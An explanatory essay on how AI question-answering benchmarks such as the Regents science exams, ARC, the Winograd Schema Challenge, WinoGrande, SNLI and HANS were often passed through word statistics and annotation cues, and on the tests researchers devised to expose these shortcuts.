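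Guessing would score 25%, and a plain search of Wikipedia scored 40.7%. The winner, Chaim Linhart, reached 59.31%. His program mainly searched study guides, quiz websites, textbooks and Wikipedia for text that matched each option, and he estimated that this alone could score up to 55%. The remaining four points or so came from surface cues, including the length of the question and its options, whether the options were numbers, and whether one of them was "none of the above".

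The next two entries scored just over 58%, also with the help of text searches. All three winners said that reaching 80% would take deeper reasoning with scientific knowledge. All three programs missed a question on what scientists can learn from earthquakes about the history of the planet. The right answer is that the continents are continually moving. One of the wrong options is that dinosaurs became extinct about 65 million years ago, which is true but has nothing to do with earthquakes.

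### Search and word association

Two of Aristo's early components, or "solvers", had no model of science. The *retrieval* solver joins the question to each option, sends the combined text to a search engine, and picks the option whose best matching sentence scores highest. It does well on a question about which property of air a barometer measures, because the web contains sentences like "A barometer measures the pressure of air molecules."

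The other solver doesn't need a matching sentence. It measures how strongly the words of the question and the words of an option go together, using *pointwise mutual information*:

PMI(*q*, *a*) = log [ *p*(*q*, *a*) / (*p*(*q*) *p*(*a*)) ]

Here *p*(*q*) is the proportion of ten-word stretches of text that contain the question word, *p*(*a*) is the proportion that contain the option, and *p*(*q*, *a*) is the proportion that contain both. If the two words were unrelated, the fraction would be about 1 and its logarithm about 0.

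Suppose a collection has a million such stretches and "barometer" appears in 100 of them. With invented counts for the four options, the calculation looks like this:

| Option | Stretches with the option | Stretches with the option and "barometer" | Fraction | PMI (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| speed | 4,000 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| **pressure** | 2,000 | 40 | 200 | **2.3** |
| humidity | 500 | 2 | 40 | 1.6 |
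| temperature | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 1.0 |

For "pressure", the fraction is 0.00004 / (0.0001 × 0.002) = 200. The solver picks "pressure", which is correct. "Temperature" appears with "barometer" more often than "humidity" does, but it gets a lower value because it is a much more common word.

The question could offer "mercury", the liquid in old barometers, instead of "speed". If "mercury" appears in 300 stretches, 15 of them with "barometer", the fraction is 500 and the PMI is 2.7, so the solver now picks "mercury". A pupil would find the new question easier, because mercury isn't a property of air.

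The real solver averages the PMI over all pairs of words and short phrases in the question and the option, but it has the same weakness. Its counts contain some information about the subject, since people write about barometers and pressure together for a reason, but they don't show whether a barometer measures pressure or contains it. In the roller-skate question, "sand" tends to appear with "surface", and "grass" with "race". The question also says that fourth graders are planning the race, and "graders" tends to appear with "gravel" because a grader is also a machine for smoothing roads.

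In *Question Answering via Integer Programming over Semi-Structured Knowledge*, Khashabi, Khot and colleagues (2016) tested this weakness on 108 fourth-grade questions. They searched the web for each question and replaced the three wrong options with the words that came up most often. For a question about which month has the longest period of daylight in New York State, the options became "eastern", "June", "history" and "years", so a child could answer it without knowing any astronomy.

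| Solver | Original options | Misleading options |
|---|---|---|
| Word association | 73.6% | 49.2% |
| Retrieval | 70.7% | 56.9% |
| TableILP | 85.0% | 74.5% |

TableILP, their own solver, looks for chains of facts in tables, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that the summer solstice there falls in June. Its 85% score is inflated, because the tables' designers had used these same 108 questions as a guide. On 129 unseen questions, TableILP scored 61.5%, word association 60.7% and retrieval 58.5%. Organized knowledge made the program harder to mislead but hardly changed its score on ordinary questions, so the three solvers would have seemed equally good from the exam results alone.

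Aristo's solvers missed different questions, so combining them helped. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2016) report in *Combining Retrieval, Statistics, and Inference to Answer Elementary Science Questions* that a version of Aristo with combined solvers scored 71.3% on fourth-grade questions.

The institute later used the two simple solvers to build a harder test, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge or ARC (no relation to the ARC-AGI puzzles). Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, ran both solvers on 7,787 science questions and put the 2,590 that both got wrong into a "Challenge Set". One of these questions is which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but "mineral" is strongly associated with "hardness", another option.

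At least one solver had correctly answered each of the other questions, which made up two thirds of the total. Guessing inflates this figure, because two programs guessing independently would between them get about 44% of four-option questions right. The filter still worked, since three neural networks adapted from leading systems on other language tests did no better than guessing on the Challenge Set, within the margin of error.

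### Above 90%

*From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) describes a later Aristo with eight solvers, which still included retrieval and word association. Its score on eighth-grade questions had risen from about 73% in 2018 to 91.6%. The improvement came mainly from BERT and RoBERTa, neural networks trained to fill in missing words in large amounts of text. Aristo's builders trained them further on reading comprehension exams and then on science questions. For each option, Aristo gives a network the question, the option and some retrieved sentences, and the network produces a score. The option with the highest score is the network's answer.

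Aristo's score of 91.6% on the eighth-grade exam covers only about a quarter of the questions, because Aristo skipped every question that had a diagram or needed a written answer. It scored 83.5% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in the twelfth-grade exam, and 64.3% on the Challenge Set.

Aristo's builders ran several checks to find out what explained its scores. Aristo scored similarly on exams from 2017 to 2019, which were not in the builders' data. A version trained to answer from the options alone scored only 38%, so the wording of the options could not explain much of the result.

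They also tested Aristo with misleading options, as Khashabi and colleagues had done with the older solvers. They tried many wrong options for each question and added four that fooled the program, making eight options. Aristo's score fell by about 10%, whereas word association had lost a third of its score in the earlier test. The comparison favours Aristo because its builders retrained it on questions with misleading options before measuring the drop. The small drop shows that Aristo could be trained to handle such options, but not how far its score would have fallen without the extra training.

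Other checks gave Aristo new kinds of question without extra training. When a question asked which of four people was *not* tall, Aristo was right 94% of the time. Another test reversed a word such as "increase" in each question, which changed the correct answer. Aristo answered both versions correctly in 67% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. These results are an advance on word association, which almost ignores the word "not".

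However, Aristo scored 6% on simple counting. In a typical question, Daniel picks up a football, drops it and gets some milk, and the task is to say how many objects he is holding. Aristo did worse than guessing because it usually chose "three", which was rarely right. It also failed a question about how long the Moon takes to orbit the Earth. It chose 365 days instead of 30, even though it had retrieved several sentences giving the time as about 27.3 days.

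### What any fool knows

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had warned of such gaps since 2014. In *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, Davis (2018) argues that examiners leave out anything that "any fool knows", because asking a question every pupil will get right is pointless. As with IQ scores, we therefore learn less from a program's pass than from a pupil's, because a pupil certainly knows basic facts, such as that a dead cow stays dead, and a program may not.

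Davis also found faults in the questions themselves. In one, the noon temperatures in a city on four Wednesdays in March are 42, 45, 48 and 51, and the test-taker has to predict the temperature on the fifth. The expected answer is 54. A program that continues the series, as Sanghi and Dowe's did, is much easier to write than one that recognizes that weather doesn't work this way. Davis also noticed that the exam used very similar questions from year to year, so a program trained on old papers could get an unrealistically high score.

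Davis overestimated the exams in one respect. He wrote that the problems "cannot be solved using statistics over surface features", but word association later solved about 60% of the fourth-grade multiple-choice questions that had no diagrams.

As an alternative, Davis (2015), in *How to Write Science Questions that are Easy for People*, proposed tests that a ten-year-old would find easy but a computer would not. The sample questions include these:

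- Sally's cow died yesterday. When will it be alive again?
- Can you fold a watermelon?
- When Ed was born, his mother was in Los Angeles and his father was in Boston. Where was Ed born?
- George spilled a little bleach into his milk. Can he safely drink the milk if he takes care not to swallow the bleach?

The watermelon question is hard to answer by retrieval because people rarely write down that watermelons don't fold. The bleach question requires combining facts that probably appear in different places, such as that bleach is poisonous even when diluted and that mixed liquids are hard to separate. Davis also saw that if every silly scenario were impossible, programmers would soon notice and have their programs always answer "impossible". The test therefore needs some scenarios that are possible but pointless, like putting a tomato on top of a watermelon.

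Clark and Etzioni replied that school exams do test everyday knowledge, though indirectly. In one Regents question, a student puts one plant near a sunny window and an identical plant in a dark room, and the test-taker must say what the experiment tests. Answering it requires knowing that a plant put near a window is then near the window, and that a dark room has no light. They added that anyone who writes common-sense questions by hand risks testing only their own idea of common sense.

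The second point is a fair criticism of Davis's proposal. The first describes how a person would answer the question, but a program might answer it another way. Davis agreed that the plant question was good, but thought that a program could pass the exams with very little everyday knowledge. For the roller-skate question, it might check which surface appears most often in web pages about children's races. Aristo's results mostly support Davis, since a program that scored 91.6% in eighth-grade science could not work out how many things Daniel was holding.

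### The Todai Robot

A Japanese project provides evidence for both sides. In 2011 Noriko Arai, a mathematician at the National Institute of Informatics, set out to build a program that could get into the University of Tokyo, or Todai, by 2021. Applicants take a national multiple-choice test, then the university's own written exam. The "robot" was mainly a collection of programs for different subjects, and people modified or annotated the questions before giving them to some of these programs.

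In a 2016 mock version of the national test, the Todai robot scored 525 out of 950, according to DOGO Books' *Japanese AI Robot To Get A "Real" Job* (2016). That was well short of the 80% Todai requires, but Study International's *If robots can read and write better than us* reports that the robot was in the top 20% of students and qualified for 60% of Japanese universities. This ranking was for the national test, although some headlines said the robot had beaten 80% of applicants on Todai's own exam. It was strongest in mathematics. Fujitsu (2016) reports a standard score of 76.2 on a mock Todai paper, on a scale where the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10.

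In the 2017 talk *Can a Robot Pass a University Entrance Exam?*, Arai explains that the robot did all this without understanding what it read. To write a 600-word history essay, for instance, it retrieved sentences from textbooks and Wikipedia and combined them.

Retrieval was not always enough. In an interview published by the Government of Japan (2016), Arai said that the robot's world history score owed much to thousands of common-sense facts that people had entered by hand, because the test is written for people who already know them. This supports Clark and Etzioni's claim that exams indirectly require everyday knowledge. It also supports Davis, because a few thousand facts chosen for one exam are far fewer than any applicant knows.

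Arai was alarmed that a program like this could beat most applicants, and suspected that many of them weren't reading for meaning either. In *Reading Skill Test to Diagnose Basic Language Skills in Comparison to Machines*, Arai, Todo and Arai (2017) tested Japanese pupils on six basic reading skills. Almost half of the junior high school pupils did no better than software at working out which parts of a sentence belong together. More than half of the seventh graders did no better than random guessing on questions about inferences and definitions.

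Some of these pupils may have been unlucky or not trying, but the results were not just noise. *The Limits of AI* reports a correlation of 0.8 between scores on the reading test and on high school entrance exams. So exam scores are good evidence of how well pupils read, though not of how well the Todai Robot reads.

### Language models take the exams

In 2016 the project stopped trying to get its robot into Todai, partly because its programs could not grasp meaning across a broad range of subjects. Scores in individual subjects kept improving. In 2019 a program by the telephone company NTT scored 185 out of 200 on the national test's written English paper, according to the National Institute of Informatics (*AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam*). In a 2023 podcast interview with ACM, a computing society, Arai said that the robot would get into Todai if it were combined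 with ChatGPT.

Multiple-choice school science is no longer a challenge for the leading language models. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered 96.3% of ARC's Challenge Set correctly, and today's models are much stronger. They can also explain why nobody can fold a watermelon, but Davis's questions have been online for more than a decade, so new ones of the same kind would better test everyday knowledge.

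## The Winograd Schema Challenge: a test designed to defeat cheap tricks

Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of everyday knowledge, in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test. Ernest Davis later helped to write it, five years before he published his questions about dead cows and watermelons. Its defence against shortcuts is different from theirs: each question has a twin that differs by a word or two and has the opposite answer. A language model scored 90% on the test in 2019, and it is still not obvious what that score means.

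### Crocodiles and gazelles

In *On Our Best Behaviour* (2014), based on his acceptance lecture for a research award, Levesque asks whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. Hardly anyone has considered this before, but people can work out that it couldn't, because a steeplechase involves jumping over hedges and a crocodile's legs are too short for that.

A program can also reach "no" by searching for a record of a crocodile in a steeplechase and finding none. This relies on the *closed-world assumption*, which treats anything missing from the records as false. The assumption is sensible when the records are complete. If an airline's timetable lists no Tuesday flight to Lima, the airline doesn't have one. But the assumption is a poor basis for answering the crocodile question, because nobody keeps a complete list of what animals could do.

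Levesque calls this a cheap trick because it gives the right answer for a bad reason. If the question is about a gazelle, which could presumably jump the hedges, the program still says "no", because a search finds no gazelles in steeplechases either. An examiner who asked only about crocodiles, tortoises and hippos would never discover the problem.

### The trophy and the suitcase

Levesque wanted to expose programs that relied on surface form, so he paired questions that had nearly the same wording but different answers. He named them after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had used such a pair of sentences in 1972. In one sentence, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", and "they" means the councilmen. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" mean the demonstrators.

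Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012), in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, define a *Winograd schema* as a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words and contain an ambiguity that is resolved in opposite ways. Usually the ambiguity is a pronoun with two possible referents. The word that changes is the *special word*. The best known schema goes like this:

| Sentence | What is too big or too small? |
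|---|---|
| The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too **big**. | The trophy |
| The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too **small**. | The suitcase |

People know that an object won't fit inside a container if the object is too big or the container is too small. Here the trophy is supposed to go inside the suitcase, so "big" must describe the trophy and "small" must describe the suitcase.

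The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun answers "the suitcase" for either sentence, which is right for "small" and wrong for "big". Always choosing the longest option fails in the same way. Any cue that stays the same when the special word changes points to the same answer in both sentences, so a program that uses only such cues will score 50% on average, the same as guessing.

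### Rules for writing a schema

Pairing the sentences doesn't block cues that change along with the special word. Levesque and colleagues therefore added further rules:

- **The pronoun must suit both candidates.** They can be two women, two men, two objects or two groups. Otherwise "she" or "they" could give the answer away.
- **The special word must make sense for both candidates.** They reject a schema in which women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic. Pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic, so a program could ignore the rest of the sentence.
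- **Word statistics must not settle the answer.** Levesque and colleagues call such a schema "Google-proof". If a racecar zooms by a school bus because "it" was going so fast, the answer is the racecar, but "racecar" and "fast" also tend to appear together in text. A word-association program like Aristo's would get this right without considering who passed whom. They replaced the racecar with a delivery truck.
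- **People must find both answers obvious.** If Frank was jealous when Bill said that "he" had won, the winner is clearly Bill. But changing "jealous" to "pleased" doesn't make the winner Frank, since Frank might be pleased for Bill.

The last rule ensures that people score close to 100%, rather than blocking a surface cue. That way, no one can blame a program's mistakes on unclear questions.

Levesque and colleagues expected that a program would need knowledge of space, time, emotions and social life to pass. They thought the most likely way to succeed was to write this knowledge down in a formal language, as Lenat was doing with Cyc. If statistical methods worked better, they wrote, "so be it". But they also said that a program using statistics alone would go against the spirit of the test, though nothing in the scoring ruled out such a program.

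The rules were also harder to apply than they look. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that Davis could write about three schemas an hour, and that many promising ideas failed. In one, Tom's books are full of mistakes, and "some of them" are either foolish (the mistakes) or worthless (the books). But "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book", so a program could pick the right answer from word frequency alone, and Davis found no way to fix this. The designers mostly checked for such associations by counting Google results, a method Kocijan and colleagues now consider much too crude. The standard collection ended up with only 273 sentences.

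Some researchers doubted the test from the start. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, warned Davis in a 2011 email that it would lead to "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one kind of problem but no progress on understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it.

### From guessing to 90%

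The only contest took place in 2016 and offered $25,000 for a program that scored at least 90%, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The first round consisted of 60 ambiguous pronouns from published texts, which are easier to collect than schemas but don't come in pairs. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz had tested a larger set of questions on 21 people, who gave the intended answer 91% of the time, and selected the ones people agreed on most reliably (*Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, 2016).

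Random answers would have scored 45%. The best of the six programs, by Quan Liu and colleagues, scored 58%, though the press report gives the top score as 48%. Most of the others contained only the facts needed for the examples published in advance, and they did no better than chance on new ones. The organizers had also prepared 60 schema sentences, but the contest never reached them.

Within three and a half years, scores on the 273 sentences rose as follows:

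| Date | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules and web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Several language models combined | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on WinoGrande | 90.1% |

People score between 92% and 96% on most tests of this kind. The 72.5% result came from Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, as Hovy had predicted.

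Programs that reasoned from explicit knowledge fell behind because someone had to prepare that knowledge. One such program solved 84.2% of a slightly larger collection when people analysed the sentences and supplied the relevant facts by hand, but fewer than half when software analysed the sentences.

The language models needed no such help. A model like GPT-2 estimates the probability of each word given the words before it, and multiplying these estimates gives the probability of a whole sentence. To answer the trophy question, a program writes the sentence twice, once ending with "the trophy is too big" and once with "the suitcase is too big", and picks the version to which the model gives a higher probability. No step in this procedure explicitly uses facts about size or containers, but the model's estimates could still reflect knowledge of them.

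### WinoGrande

The last method in the table used WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar questions. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, which also developed Aristo, collected the questions from paid online workers. They gave each worker a random topic for inspiration and told them to avoid questions that word association could answer. Other workers then checked the questions.

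Sakaguchi and colleagues didn't rely on people to notice every cue. They also used a filter, which works like this:

1. A RoBERTa network converts each question into a list of numbers.
2. The filter trains many simple statistical models, each on a random part of the collection, to predict the answer from these numbers.
3. It discards questions that more than three quarters of the models get right.
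4. It repeats the process with the questions that remain.

If such a simple model can predict an answer, the question probably contains a cue. For example, advanced rock climbing is associated with being strong rather than weak. The filter left 12,282 questions.

Kocijan and colleagues found that it still let through some poor questions. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is which of them had terrible nerves. As in the racecar example, word association gives away the answer, because "anxiety" and "nerves" go together. In another, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because one or the other "were square", but the sentence has already said which are square.

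The filter also often discarded one sentence of a pair and kept the other. By Kocijan and colleagues' count, 56% of the remaining questions had no twin, and so lacked the main protection against cues the filter had not removed. Figures in *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) suggest this mattered. The paper's RoBERTa model scored 78.3% on 1,267 filtered questions but only 71.5% on the 568 that still had twins, which implies a score of about 84% on the rest.

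WinoGrande didn't hold out for long. People scored 94%, and RoBERTa began at 79.1%. By 2021 the best model was at 91.3%.

### Swapping the candidates

Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, looked for shortcuts by swapping the two possible answers in a sentence. In one example, Emma doesn't pass the ball to Janie although "she" saw that Janie was open. "She" is Emma, but when the names are swapped, the correct answer becomes Janie. A model that picks Emma both times is responding to the name rather than to what happened.

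The swap works for 131 of the 273 sentences, but not for the trophy sentence, because suitcases don't go inside trophies. The last column shows how often a program changed its answer after the swap, which it should always do.

| Program | Correct before the swap | Correct after the swap | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 language models combined | 63.4% | 53.4% | 44.3% |
| GPT-2, larger version | 67.9% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
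| Rules and web searches | 58.8% | 58.8% | 90.1% |

The combined models changed their answer less often than a coin toss would have. These figures mean that they got both versions right for only 40 of the 131 sentences, or 31%, when guessing would give 25%. Much of their apparent progress was therefore not real. GPT-2 got both versions right for 61, or 47%, which is well above guessing but far below 68%.

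The program that relied on rules and web searches was the most consistent because it never used the candidates' names. It changed its answer every time except when it found no evidence and guessed. It was also wrong about 40% of the time, so consistency is necessary for understanding these sentences but far from enough.

Trichelair and colleagues also asked people to find schemas that broke the Google-proof rule, and identified 37. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs more often than trees. GPT-2 solved 92% of these 37 and 66% of the rest. The gap is large, but the 37 are such a small part of the test that leaving them out lowers GPT-2's overall score only from 69% to 66%.

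### Scoring pairs and removing the context

These tests involved models that scored below 70%. Elazar and colleagues examined a RoBERTa model, trained on WinoGrande, that scored about 90%. They first changed the scoring to give the model a point only when it answered both sentences of a pair correctly. Under this scoring, guessing earns 25%, and a model that ignores the special word earns zero.

The model's score fell from 89.71% to 79.41% when a pair counted as correct only if both sentences were right. Some drop is inevitable under this rule. A model that makes mistakes at random on 10% of sentences will get both sentences right in about 81% of pairs, so the ten-point fall is not in itself a sign of cheating. The model's 28 mistakes came from 28 different pairs. In each of those pairs, it must have chosen the same candidate both times, as if the special word had not changed. In the other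 108 pairs, it switched correctly.

Next they removed part of each sentence. One version deleted the two candidates, leaving something like "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase.

| What the model saw | Original schemas, single | Original schemas, pairs | WinoGrande, single | WinoGrande, pairs |
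|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| Sentence without the candidates | 60.7% | 40.4% | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% | 53.1% | 22.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Elazar and colleagues expected people to be unable to solve the shortened sentences, so they took any score above chance as evidence of cues the designers had missed. On the original schemas, the model scored clearly above chance. Some cues are easy to find. In one schema, Sam has broken his ankles and is walking with crutches, and in a month "they" should be unnecessary. "Unnecessary" suits crutches better than ankles, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

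The model also solved both versions of the trophy schema from the last few words alone. The phrase "because it is too large" gives no reason to choose the trophy, but hundreds of articles have used this example and RoBERTa's training data included many web pages, so the model had probably memorized the answer. Levesque and colleagues had foreseen this problem, and called the test Google-proof only on the assumption that nobody had posted the answers online. The training data for GPT-3, which scored 88.3%, also included some of the questions.

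The version without the candidates is a less convincing test of cheating. If something doesn't fit into something else because it is too large, and the options are a trophy and a suitcase, you can guess that the suitcase is the container and choose the trophy. That takes the kind of knowledge the schema is supposed to test. So the 40% in the table probably overstates the effect of surface cues, and even 40% is only about half of the model's score with the whole sentence.

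### What the models had before the extra training

Elazar and colleagues also questioned where the model's ability came from. RoBERTa had been trained on tens of thousands of WinoGrande questions. In one of these, a steel property was harder than a wooden one. This could help with a schema in which a large ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of steel. But that schema's twin replaces steel with styrofoam, and no practical number of examples could cover every material. They argue that a model should learn such facts elsewhere and use training questions only to learn the format.

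To test models without this practice, researchers replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and left the special word blank. For example, the model had to choose "large" or "small" to complete "The trophy doesn't fit because the trophy is too ___." The best model, ALBERT, completed both sentences correctly in 57.6% of the original pairs but only 20.8% of the WinoGrande pairs, below the 25% expected from guessing.

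They conclude that the models perform at random without practice. This follows from the WinoGrande result but is hard to reconcile with the result on the original schemas. They discount those schemas because of the cues in them, yet ALBERT still completed 54.8% of the pairs after they removed the 37 sentences that word association could solve. They also acknowledge that many WinoGrande sentences sound unnatural, which might confuse a model trained on ordinary text. When they gave ALBERT practice questions, it improved suddenly after about 500. They suggest that it may already have had some of the knowledge and only needed to learn how to apply it.

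Later models make the objection about practice less important. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande when given five examples in its prompt. Five examples can teach a model the format of the questions but very little about things such as steel. GPT-4's training data could still have included WinoGrande questions.

### Missed cues or acquired knowledge

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's designers, accept that it failed. They write that they had wanted a test that was easy for people, simple to mark and able to measure common sense, but achieved only the first two aims. In their view, they were wrong to assume that, like people, programs would have to use everyday knowledge to interpret these pronouns. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) takes a similar view and compares the test's weaknesses to those of the Turing test.

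The evidence supports part of this. The designers missed cues, the models memorized some examples, and combined language models in 2018 did little more than guess on swapped sentences. But missed cues don't explain most of the later scores. A model that gets both sentences right in 108 of 136 pairs is using the special word, and it needs the rest of the sentence to do so. This is hard to describe without saying that the model has acquired some information about how things fit into other things, or about why people refuse permits.

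But that information may be narrow. Kocijan and colleagues point out that people who know a large object won't fit in a small container can use this fact to pack a suitcase, lay out a picture on a page or pour milk into a bottle. A model trained on pronoun questions might be able to use it only for pronouns. The schemas also leave out a great deal. They contain almost nothing about farming or knitting, and only one involves what somebody knows about another person's beliefs. As with IQ tests, we can draw broader conclusions from a person's high score than from a program's.

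In 2013, the researcher Charles Ortiz suggested learning more by asking for the reasons behind an answer. When others tried this around 2020, models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the correct explanation from a list. This evidence is now out of date, since current language models can readily explain why a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase. The designers had left explanations out because they saw no clear way to mark them. Kocijan and colleagues remark that if the test had included explanations, they would probably have ended up writing about how hard it was to mark them.

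## Answering with part of the question removed

Elazar and colleagues ran a *partial-input test* when they deleted the trophy and the suitcase from a Winograd sentence. In such a test, a system must answer with an essential part of the question removed. If it scores well above chance, the rest of the question contains clues to some of the answers.

Such tests became important around 2018 because neural networks could learn shortcuts that nobody had written or knew about. Bobrow wrote STUDENT's rule that "is" means "equals", and anyone could read it in his program. A neural network instead learns its rules from thousands of example questions and answers, and if these contain a surface cue, it may learn to rely on that cue.

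### Does one sentence follow from another?

Researchers found many of these shortcuts in *natural language inference*. In this task, a system receives two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and chooses one of three labels. Suppose the premise is that two dogs are running through a field:

- **Entailment** means that the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise. An example is "There are animals outdoors."
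- **Neutral** means that it might be true. An example is "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- **Contradiction** means that it is definitely not true. An example is "The pets are sitting on a couch."

These examples come from the instructions for SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 such pairs that a Stanford group released in 2015. The premises were photo captions. Workers hired online wrote one hypothesis for each label for every caption. A later collection, MultiNLI, added premises from fiction, letters and telephone calls.

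Nobody can tell whether the pets are on a couch without reading the premise. A classifier given only the hypotheses should therefore do no better than one that always picks the most common label. Two groups tested this independently. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple program based only on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network.

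| Collection | Always the commonest label | Word-based program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, familiar kinds of text | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, new kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Certain words predicted the label. Poliak and colleagues found that "nobody" occurs 52 times in SNLI, always in a contradiction. Contradictions also account for 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" and 84% of the 49 occurrences of "cat". "Tall" and "because" are associated with neutral, and "instrument" with entailment.

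The workers had to write many sentences and evidently developed habits for writing them quickly. To contradict a caption about almost any activity, they could write that the person was asleep. Many of the photographs showed dogs, so changing the dog to a cat also worked. For a neutral sentence, they added a detail or a purpose that the caption didn't mention, which made these sentences longer. For an entailed sentence, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument", or removed words. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of this, since the example about the dogs contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose.

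### How a few cues add up

A small example with invented numbers shows how such habits produce a high score. Suppose a collection has 300 hypotheses, 100 with each label, and three kinds of cue:

| Cue in the hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general word, such as "animal" | **30** | 10 | 5 |
| A purpose or a "because" | 2 | **25** | 3 |
| A negation or "sleeping" | 3 | 5 | **32** |
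| None of these | **65** | 60 | 60 |

A classifier does best by giving each row its commonest label. It gets 30 + 25 + 32 + 65 = 152 sentences right, or 51%, compared with 33% for guessing. In general, if *n*(*c*, *l*) is the number of sentences with cue *c* and label *l*, and *N* is the total, the accuracy is

(1/*N*) × Σ*ᶜ* max*ˡ* *n*(*c*, *l*)

Only 115 of the 300 sentences contain a cue. The classifier gets 76% of those right and 35% of the others, so most of its advantage comes from the sentences with a cue. If the workers had used negations equally often under every label, the third row would predict the label no better than guessing.

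Gururangan and colleagues point out that every individual example may be correct. A sentence with "nobody" in it may be a valid contradiction of its caption. The fault is in how often such words appear with one label, so an editor who checks the items one at a time won't find it.

Deleting the items with cues can also create new cues. Removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word only in neutral and entailed sentences, so it would become a cue for those instead.

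### Cues and knowledge

Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only classifier on ten collections. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, for different reasons. In one collection, the designers made some of the false hypotheses by swapping in a word that didn't fit, as in "That is the way the system creations". The classifier could often reject these because they were ungrammatical. Only 20% of 50 hypotheses it correctly labelled as not entailed were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 it correctly labelled as entailed.

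Another collection includes the hypotheses that some experts were sentient and that a campaign was sentient. The classifier got 87% of the collection's examples right without the premises, beating the best published result for a system given both sentences. But a system may get these examples right by using knowledge of the world, such as that experts are sentient and campaigns aren't. A partial-input score doesn't show whether a system used that kind of knowledge or relied on a trick of wording.

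To see how systems behave when they have both sentences, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into "easy" ones, which their program had got right without the premise, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI it scored about 88% and 64%.

They concluded that such systems relied heavily on the cues. The gap suggests that the overall scores overstated the systems' ability, though the hard items may also be harder for other reasons. But a system that used only the same cues as their program would have got nearly all the hard items wrong, so a system that scored 73% on them must often have been using the premise.

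### HANS and word overlap

Some shortcuts depend on comparing the premise with the hypothesis, so a test that hides the premise can't detect them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that systems were using rules based on word overlap. The simplest is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* introduced a challenge set called HANS to test for three such rules, with items where each rule works and items where it fails.

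| Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is... | Rule works | Rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
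| a complete clause of the premise | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

They tested four systems that had learned the task from MultiNLI. All four were almost always right when the rules worked, but most scores fell below 10% when the rules failed, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test but was wrong on every item that swapped the two people's roles, like the one about the doctors and the lawyer.

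As with the reworded quiz about luthiers, scores this far below chance point to a shortcut. People did not show this pattern. Online workers did about equally well whether the rules worked or failed, averaging 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%.

The examples in MultiNLI had done little to steer the systems away from the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that supported it and only 261 that contradicted it. About half of the 261 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a system could have handled them with a separate rule about negation.

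They then added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8%. After this, all the systems did very well on HANS except one that did not use word order. This suggests that the earlier failure was mainly due to the training data.

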